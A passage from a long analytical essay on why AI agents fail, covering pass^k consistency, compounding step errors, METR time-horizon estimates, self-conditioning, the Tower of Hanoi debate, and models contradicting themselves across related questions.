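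Renaud de la Gueronniere of Toloka, a company that sells data and testing for AI, argues in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (2026) that most failures are of this kind. The article describes more than 75,000 runs by 18 models on about 1,000 office tasks. The best model reliably finished about half the tasks, and the failures were stable and similar across models. Failures shared by every model can also mean that the benchmark is wrong, as with the 24 faulty airline tasks, since no agent can pass a task with an incorrect answer key.

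### Whether pass^k only restates accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that equally accurate agents can differ in consistency, as Systems A and B do, because current agents are far from perfect. This is their reply to the objection that a low pass^k is just low accuracy measured more severely, since agents that got better at their tasks would also become more consistent. They concede that the objection holds for a perfect agent.

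The GAIA scores support them. One agent has an accuracy of 68.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.84, while GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.60. Since pass^2 is accuracy minus the average of p(1 − p), these figures imply that the first agent succeeds twice in a row about 63% of the time and GPT-5.5 only about 49%. The 6-point gap in accuracy becomes a gap of about 14 points when the agents must succeed twice. Further down the table, an agent with 30.8% accuracy is slightly more likely to succeed twice in a row than one with 33.2%.

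### When the user explains the task gradually

Conversation is another source of variation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared how 15 models performed when given a complete instruction at once and when a simulated user revealed the details over several turns. Average performance across six kinds of writing and problem-solving tasks was 39% lower in the longer conversations.

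"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" separates a model's aptitude (how well it does in its better runs) from its reliability (how close its worse runs come to its better ones). From single-turn to multi-turn conversations, aptitude fell somewhat and reliability fell a lot. When a model took a wrong turn early in the conversation, it usually did not recover.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models later than those in that study still do worse when the details arrive gradually. They trained smaller models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, to respond to gradual instructions as they would to the full instruction. These models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. The training used no answers from a stronger model, so the smaller models must already have had most of the ability they needed.

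Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that the models have the ability but dispute that unreliability is the root cause. They argue that the model misjudges what the user wants, and a method aimed at that mismatch reduced the loss considerably. The two accounts are compatible, because a model that guesses missing details may guess differently each time, and its results will then vary even if it carries out each guess perfectly. The inconsistency is then a symptom of the guessing, and making the model guess the same way every time would make its results steadier but no more likely to be what the user wanted.

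## Do small errors explain failure on long tasks?

An agent that rarely makes mistakes will still fail most long tasks if a single mistake spoils the result. Small errors could therefore account for many agent failures without any fault in memory, planning or composition. Testing this requires calculating how often small errors alone would make an agent fail, then checking whether real agents fail more often.

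### Multiplying small risks

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error is fatal. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, it completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its success rate falls to 50% at a task length of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. An agent with 99% accuracy per step reaches that point at 69 steps and one with 99.9% accuracy at 693, though the two would score almost the same on a single-step test. For this reason, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

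Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of those errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 0.999^100, or about 90%. Reducing its error rate per step tenfold, without any repairs, would have the same effect.

Checking can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that models sometimes spoil correct answers when prompted to reconsider, and recommends counting spoiled answers as well as repaired ones. Suppose the agent wrongly "corrects" one in 200 of its correct steps. Its lasting error rate becomes 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 0.6%, and its success rate over 100 steps drops from 90% to 55%.

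Steps are hard to count in real work, so researchers often measure length in time. Under a *constant hazard*, the risk of failure in each minute of the task is always the same. If that risk is λ, the agent completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt), and its success rate falls to q at length −ln(q)/λ. Dividing the length for 80% success by the length for 50% removes λ:

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

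An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks should therefore complete 80% of its 19-minute tasks and 99% of tasks that take about 52 seconds.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known data on task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time.

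METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It estimates the length of tasks for which it has no reliable human times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates. They measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

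The table compares METR's horizons with the ratio that a constant hazard predicts.

| Model and date of estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 | 55 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| o3, 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |
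| Prediction under a constant hazard | | | 0.32 |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For most of these models, success falls more gradually with task length than a constant hazard predicts. But a ratio of 0.25 is weak evidence, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026 and the two estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall on opposite sides of the prediction.

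The ratio for Opus 4.6 is harder to dismiss, though the model's horizon is very uncertain. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a corrected 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the 50% horizon were only 5.3 hours, an 80% horizon of one hour would give a ratio of only about 0.2.

The uncertainty is so large because METR is running out of hard tasks. Its January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on five of those. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

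The measured times people take to complete tasks are another source of error, because METR's method leaves out their failed attempts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting these attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time, about 196 days over the whole period, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

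METR's repeated runs suggest that accumulated slips cannot fully explain failure on long tasks, because GPT-5 repeatedly fails the same tasks and random slips would not cause that. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. If each task had an independent 50% chance of success on each run, 97% would have mixed results after six runs. If GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on the mixed tasks, two thirds of its failed runs come from tasks it never solved.

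### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the constant hazard as an explanation for METR's results. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by starting again on the second day. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

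Ord reasoned that a long task contains many subtasks, all of which have to succeed. An exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. If this explanation is right, it suggests that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord presented the fit as suggestive and called for formal tests.

People's results did not follow the constant-hazard curve. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting mistakes. Ord also noted that the human results combine people of different ability, which by itself makes the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

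Later analyses replaced the exponential curve with a *Weibull curve*, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and appears to fall as the task goes on if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found κ was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord then abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines during a task.

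Zhao objects that METR's curve can't show this, because it compares different tasks rather than following one task from start to finish. For example, half of all tasks could be hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half could be easy, with a half-life of 4 hours.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% |
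| 4 hours | almost 0% | 50% | 25% |

With a constant hazard, an average success rate of 45% at one hour would fall to 4% at four hours (0.45 to the fourth power), not 25%. The agent's risk stays constant within each task, but it appears to fall over time because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Repeated runs of the same task also help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two successes in a row at a one-hour task should be as likely as one success at a similar two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. By the same reasoning, the task length at which four runs in a row have an even chance of all succeeding should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría that found this length to be shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4.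 In Zhao's model, that corresponds to a risk that rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised conclusion.

That reading also assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with two open reasoning models, using a task in which software can check every step. Each model did the same problem at two lengths, one with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, accuracy on the shared opening steps was lower when the task was longer. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt, which accounted for about half of it in one model.

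Accumulated error does not explain why these models failed the opening steps, because little could have accumulated by then. Li and colleagues similarly found that models reason less about each question when a prompt contains more questions. Zhao's result comes from an artificial task, and Zhao does not claim that it extends to METR's tasks.

Human time may also be a poor measure of how much can go wrong for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the hazard per human minute were constant, a 30-minute task would carry 15 times the total hazard of a 2-minute task.

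### Whether reliability falls faster than expected

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim that reliability falls "super-linearly" as tasks get longer. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 2 hours or more. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds.

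Success rates on longer tasks should be compared with p^n, the rate expected if each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p. This rate already falls steeply as n grows. Khanal and colleagues make this comparison for two models, assuming that medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks have four times as many. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so its expected rate on long tasks is 0.758^4, or 33%, but it completed 22%. Mistral Nemo's expected rate on medium tasks is 29%, but it completed 12%.

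Repeating the calculation for all ten models, using their published scores with the simpler scaffold, gives a different result. The last row continues the pattern, on the assumption that there are eight times as many steps.

| Task length | Average success | Average predicted by p^n | Models below prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.3% | (starting point) | |
| Medium | 59.8% | 62% | 6 of 10 |
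| Long | 50.5% | 46% | 2 of 10 |
| Very long | 52.1% | 29% | 0 of 10 |

Reliability on the longest tasks is higher than compounding predicts, and slightly higher than on long tasks. The claim that reliability falls faster than p^n is therefore wrong, except perhaps for some models on medium tasks. This doesn't prove that the agents recover well from errors, because average success would also decline slowly if some tasks were easy and others hard.

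The type of work mattered more than its length. Software engineering scores, which give credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. If a model can make an error at any call, it has fewer chances to do so on the document task.

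Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed extra failures to errors clustering, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if a single error is fatal, clustering makes complete success more likely for a given average error rate, since ten errors in the same run ruin fewer runs than ten errors spread over ten runs. Clustering lowers the success rate only if the agent could otherwise have recovered from its errors.

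They also found that as tasks got longer, more runs ended before the agent completed the first subtask. The share rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. Accumulated error is a poor explanation for failures this early. The first subtasks of long tasks may be inherently harder, or the length of the whole task may make them harder, as in Zhao's experiments.

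### Loss of state

An agent may also fail because it loses track of what it has done. Khanal and colleagues measured the variety (entropy) of agents' tool calls over five-step windows to look for "meltdowns", in which an agent loops, contradicts earlier observations or invents tool results. DeepSeek V3 had meltdowns in 19% of very long runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, though both were among the best models on those tasks.

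This measure probably doesn't detect loss of state. Under its threshold, an agent has a meltdown if it uses at least four different tools in about five calls and the variety has just increased. An agent that reads a file, searches the web, runs a command and writes a file would qualify, even if each call made sense, but an agent that calls the same tool over and over would not. The result may only mean that better models use more kinds of tools.

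The second scaffold gave agents a notepad for recording what they had learned. If forgetting were the main problem, the notepad should have helped on long tasks, but no model's score rose, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 0.85 to 0.71. This is only weak evidence that forgetting isn't the main problem, because writing and rereading the notes also used up steps and filled the prompt.

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and starting the agent afresh on each, which they suggest could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on very long tasks from 79.8% towards its 92.9% on short ones. But if a long task were split into eight independent parts, each with a 92.9% chance of success, all eight would succeed only 55% of the time (0.929^8). The benefit comes from checking each part. If a reliable test caught every failed part and the agent could retry it once, independently, the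 success rate would rise to 99.5% for each part and 96% for all eight.

### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues studied long tasks in which the model did not have to plan or recall anything, so any mistake was one of execution. They gave it a table of many words, each with a number. At every turn they named some words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

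Accuracy at each turn fell as the conversation went on. This could have come from the length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier turns to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at the same later turn. Models made more new mistakes when the earlier turns contained more wrong answers. This effect, which they call *self-conditioning*, also occurred in larger models.

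Self-conditioning breaks the assumption that errors are independent, but it can't make an error-free run less likely, because it starts only after the first error. It matters when the agent could still recover. The agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of them would succeed on about 90% of 100-step tasks. If its error rate rose to 5% after its first error, even a repaired one, its success rate would fall to about 80%. Correcting an error may therefore not be enough if the failed attempt stays in the prompt.

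Reasoning models largely avoid self-conditioning. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, letting a model think before each answer reduced the effect, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed relatively stable in thinking mode. Thinking also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn, and GPT-5 completed more than 1,000. The tests used simple addition, so they don't show that a reasoning agent would ignore a false statement in its own notes about a customer.

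### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down completely beyond a certain level of difficulty. They tested models on puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones, even when the prompt contained a procedure for solving the puzzle.

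Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move produces a similar collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with 8 discs, 36% with 10 and less than 2% with 12. A sudden drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that reasoning has broken down.

Lawsen raised two other objections in a 2025 reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. First, the largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce, and some models wrote that they were cutting the list of moves short. They could still write a program to print the whole solution. Second, some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. There is no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the models still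 received a zero for not finding one.

The objection that some puzzles were impossible is decisive for those puzzles, but the output limit explains only part of the Hanoi result. The models were already failing at ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, or perhaps 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) found that models still had trouble at around eight discs when they could work in stages, but that they succeeded on solvable River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

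Some of Apple's other results don't look like accumulated error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct Hanoi moves in a row but went wrong within about five moves on River Crossing. A fixed error rate per move can't explain both results, though a difference in how familiar the puzzles are might. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, even though they had room to write more.

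Later systems have gone far beyond these sizes. GPT-5 did 1,000 additions in one turn, about as many as the moves needed for ten discs, though an addition is a different kind of step. Another system solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, by handling each move separately and voting on it. An agent that can run code can solve the puzzle with a short program.

### Failures that need another cause

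Ordinary errors in individual steps are enough to explain GPT-4o's small shortfall on chained school problems, and could also explain why many TravelPlanner itineraries break a commonsense rule. In such cases, making each step more accurate would fix most of the problem.

Small errors can't explain why GPT-4o mini did so much worse on web tasks with eight components than on those with three. Something about the larger tasks made their parts harder, as in Zhao's experiments. Shortening what the model has to read may help more with such tasks than a better memory. Tasks that an agent fails on every run need another explanation, such as a missing skill.

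The bank's agent failed Daniel because it recovered poorly from the tool error, when it could have corrected its plan. Loss of state may explain why the insurance agent granted one payment extension too many.

An experimenter could tell these causes apart by stopping a long run halfway and continuing it in different ways. One copy of the agent would keep its full history, including its mistakes, while another would start with a clean prompt and an accurate summary of the work so far. If both failed equally often, the remaining steps would be the problem. If the second did much better, the history would be the cause. A third copy, given a history of the same length with the old errors removed, would then show whether the errors or the length caused the failures.

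## How often do models contradict themselves across related questions?

The insurance agent in ThinkingBox recorded one thing and then did another within a single run. Models can also give conflicting answers in separate conversations, where no earlier mistake in the prompt can mislead them. Researchers look for such conflicts by asking a model several related questions, each in a fresh prompt, and checking whether the answers are consistent.

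In some tests, a model passes a set of questions only if it answers every one correctly. Ordinary errors alone would make these scores lower than accuracy on single questions, so the scores have to be compared with the independence baseline. Other tests only require that the answers could all be true together, so a model can pass even if every answer is wrong.

### The same question with different details

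The simplest related questions are two versions of the same problem that differ only in names, numbers or other surface details. Their correct answers may differ, so getting one right and the other wrong is not strictly a contradiction. But a model that understands the problem should solve both versions about equally often.

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle that gives the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. The researchers gave GPT-4 four versions with different small numbers, 60 times each. It was right almost every time on one version and wrong almost every time on another, a difference too large for random slips to explain.

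The models had no such trouble with simpler questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The total number of girls is also the number of sisters Alice's brother has, so the models could do the sum and count Alice as a girl, but they didn't do so reliably when asked how many sisters her brother has. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better, but their scores still varied a lot between versions of the puzzle. These models are from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may have been trained on the puzzle. Nezhurina and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B went from almost no success to strong results after training on such puzzles.

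GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, applies the same idea to school arithmetic. They turned 100 problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers, making 50 sets of 100 problems. Models generally did worse when the numbers changed, but GPT-4o lost less than a percentage point. Some smaller models scored 12 to 15 points higher on their best set than on their worst. Chance alone could produce gaps that large, so they don't by themselves show that the models are unstable. If a model solves each problem with probability 0.8, its scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart.

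Another result from the same study is harder to attribute to chance. When the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, accuracy fell by up to 65%. Many models subtracted the five small kiwis. Hu and colleagues later found a much smaller loss when they added irrelevant conditions to problems for two Qwen models.

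### Humanity's First Exam

A more recent test combines altered questions with repeated runs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 short prompts that the researchers considered easy for people. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the picture but keep the same logic.

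The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, deliberately chose prompts that models fail. An original qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. At least one of seven models also had to fail each variant. The researchers then removed families if fewer than three out of four people could solve the original, or if the family had ambiguous prompts or wrong reference answers. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail everyday questions. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so they didn't choose the prompts to target those models.

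Each model answered every prompt six times. If it was right c times on a prompt, the usual estimate of pass^4 is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), or C(c, 4)/15. *Family pass^4* multiplies the estimates for the four prompts in a family:

family pass^4 = [C(c₁, 4) × C(c₂, 4) × C(c₃, 4) × C(c₄, 4)] / 15⁴

This is the chance that all 16 runs succeed, and the benchmark averages it over the families. A model that gets one of its 24 attempts at a family wrong scores 5/15, or 33%, on that family. If it gives two wrong answers to the same prompt, it scores 7%, and if it gives three, it scores zero.

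The table shows results for five of the models. I calculated the last column, the independence baseline, by raising pass^4 on single prompts to the fourth power.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 on single prompts | Family pass^4 | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
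| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 7.7% |

The scores are slightly above the baseline, by 1.9 to 7.8 points for the 12 best models. Opus 5.5's fall from 91% to 63% is therefore no larger than its error rate on single prompts would produce if the four prompts were unrelated.

The four prompts in a family are versions of one question, so a model that either had or lacked the necessary skill would pass or fail all four together. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score would then be 93.8%, the same as its score on single prompts. If its failures were unrelated, the score would be the baseline, 77.4%. Its actual score of 80.5% is much closer to the baseline, so success on one version of a question is only weak evidence that the model can solve the others. Although matching the baseline on chained arithmetic problems means that chaining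 did no harm, matching it here means that the model treats the four versions almost as separate questions.

A model can be inconsistent across related questions even if its results on each question barely change between runs. GPT-6.2 Astra practically never solved about 11 of the 544 prompts and nearly always solved the rest. Those 11 were scattered over about ten families, so the model could usually solve close relatives of the questions it failed. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half came from prompts with mixed results.

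Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because the models succeed at least once in nearly every family. This seems too generous, because the 16 runs in that calculation cover four different prompts, and a model can succeed on one prompt while failing another every time.

Some variants may also be harder than their originals, since models from different companies tend to fail the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant. It produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three prompts together produced only 11. People attempted only the originals, so it is unknown whether they would find the variants equally easy. Working alone with pen and paper, they got 90.8% of the final originals right, slightly below the accuracy of the 12 best models on the whole test. If a person's errors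 were independent, someone with that accuracy would get four prompts in a row right only 68% of the time.

Most of the remaining errors involve pictures. A language model classified the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. A model that miscounts objects can reason correctly from the wrong number and still give a wrong answer. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its family pass^4 rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

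Other errors look more like the failures in earlier sections. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing a changed detail. Smaller models also made mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 of these mistakes, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

### Statements that follow from one another

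Two answers can strictly contradict each other only if one limits what the other can be. The simplest case is a statement and its negation. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) asks models to label statements about a story as true, false or unknown. If a statement is true, its negation must be false, and if a statement is unknown, its negation must be unknown too. Models sometimes give a statement and its negation labels that break these rules.

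A conditional and its *contrapositive* must also be both true or both false. For example, "If a customer has had two extensions, she cannot have another" is equivalent to "If a customer can have another extension, she has not had two." Contradictions can also involve more than two statements. If every Support Lead is a manager, and every manager may edit records, then every Support Lead may edit records. A model that accepts the first two statements and rejects the third has contradicted itself.

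*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduced ConsistencyBench, which has 493 sets of related questions, 1,904 questions in all. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1. It answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly, but its set-level consistency was only 46.7%. For the other models, the gap between the two figures was as large as 57 points.

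Ordinary error may fully explain GPT-4.1's gap. The sets contain about 3.9 questions on average, and the model's accuracy of 0.83 per question, raised to the power of 3.9, is a little over 48%. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer is right, the model scored within about two points of what unrelated errors would produce. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model contradicts itself more than its error rate implies. But a model with coherent beliefs should score above this baseline, because a wrong belief would cause several errors in the same set and leave other sets untouched.

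The result is more troubling if the score requires only that the answers be compatible. A set of correct answers is always compatible, and some sets with wrong answers are too, so unrelated errors would give a score above 48%. GPT-4.1 scored below 48%.

The largest gaps are too wide to come from unrelated errors under either definition. If a model's errors are unrelated and it is equally likely to get any question right, its accuracy can exceed its chance of getting 3.9 questions right by at most about 46 points. A gap of 57 points requires errors to be spread across the sets more evenly than chance would spread them. This could happen if a model reliably accepted conditionals but reliably rejected their contrapositives. If every set of four had one such contrapositive, the model could be 75% accurate and have no consistent sets. The evidence for the models with the largest gaps points to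 systematic contradictions, though some kinds of question may be harder than others.

Other tests separate contradiction from error more directly. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tests for cases where a model affirms every premise in separate prompts but denies the conclusion that follows from them. Its 3,200 question groups include multi-step inferences. Like the compositionality gap, this measure starts from the model's own answers, and random errors can inflate both.

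Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, check whether all of a model's answers about a case could be true together, separately from whether each answer is correct. Across 390 cases, the set consistency score was 0.56. Repairing the contradictions raised it to 0.94 while preserving accuracy on single questions, so the score evidently measures something other than accuracy.

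Contradictions also depend on the conditions under which a model answers. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* compared related answers given under the same configuration with answers given under different ones. The same-configuration answers served as a baseline for the contradictions that the models would have produced anyway. Across four models, changing the configuration roughly doubled the rate of contradictions. Writing out a chain of thought reduced contradictions in deductive questions but increased them in abductive ones, which ask for the most likely explanation.

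*LogiConBench* (2026) reports that leading models exceed 95% on older tests of logical consistency, but that the best of 14 models got only 34% on its hardest task. That task requires finding all the consistent ways to label a list of statements, and one omission makes the answer wrong. The score therefore measures how well a model works out which statements are compatible, rather than how often its own answers conflict.

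### A fact and its reverse

A model may recall a fact in only one direction. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. They called this the *reversal curse*.

Part of the difference could come from how often each name appears in the training data. To rule this out, Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as a fictional woman having directed a fictional film. When the training text put her name before the description, the models could not produce the name from the description, and the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

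The main cause appears to be that models learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. A sentence with Cruise's name first therefore teaches a model to produce "Pfeiffer" after "Cruise", but not "Cruise" after "Pfeiffer". In 2024, Zhu and colleagues showed mathematically, for simplified models including a one-layer transformer, that strengthening the link from one token to another need not strengthen the reverse link. In the same year, Golovneva and colleagues reduced the problem by also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. This supports the explanation, because the reversed text contained no new facts.

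The reversal curse is more a gap in recall than a conflict between beliefs. Models have the logic they need, since they can easily name Pfeiffer's son if the prompt states that she is Cruise's mother. A model that answers "I don't know" has not contradicted itself either, because that answer is compatible with any fact.

Tests of composition can be distorted when a model can recall a fact in one direction but not the other. Suppose a question asks in which film Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son played a naval pilot. An experimenter might check the first step by asking who Tom Cruise's mother is, get the right answer, and then record a compositional failure when the model can't answer the whole question. But the model failed because it couldn't name Pfeiffer's son, which is the first step in answering the question.

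### A whole question and its parts

A model's answer to a combined question can be checked against its answers to the steps involved. In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran this check on GPT-3 and GPT-4 models using nested arithmetic. For (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), they first asked the model for 2 × 3. If it answered 6, they asked for 6 + (6 / 2) and compared the result with its direct answer to the original expression. They also had models translate questions about American geography into a formal query language, then checked whether the translation of a phrase reappeared in the translation of the whole question.

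GPT-4 and the best GPT-3 model were compositionally consistent less than 50% of the time on arithmetic and less than 65% of the time on geography. The geography figure is an upper bound because the consistency check was looser than the definition. In 90% of the inconsistent arithmetic cases, the model solved the smaller expression correctly but gave two different totals for the larger one.

These figures partly measure accuracy. The arithmetic score counts a case as consistent only if the answer to the smaller expression is correct. The expressions could have up to five levels of nesting and numbers up to 999, and the models had to give each total directly. Two totals usually match only when both are correct, because there are so many possible wrong answers. If a model got 60% of the original totals right and 70% of the simplified ones, and its errors on the two were unrelated, its totals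 would match only about 42% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that consistency rose roughly in line with correctness across models, as this reasoning predicts.

In a 2023 test, models had to pick out their own continuation of a text from five options. Three smaller GPT-3 models did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, and the largest scored 26% to 31% on Wikipedia articles. GPT-4 reached about 60% on everyday dialogue when the options were six words long. More capable models were better at predicting their own output, but they were still far from reliable.

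Both compositional tasks have correct answers, and so do the factual questions in Bottman and colleagues' more recent work on operadic consistency, which makes it hard to separate inconsistency from error. Chen and colleagues' question about the best film of 2022 would avoid this problem because it has no correct answer.

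## Do inconsistent answers predict wrong ones?

Part of the link between inconsistency and error is logical, because two different answers to a question with one right answer can't both be correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions directly and then again step by step, and its two answers differ on 30 of them. At least 30 of its 200 answers must be wrong, so the average error rate of the two methods is at least 15%. One method could still be right every time, but then the other would be wrong on all 30 questions where they differ.

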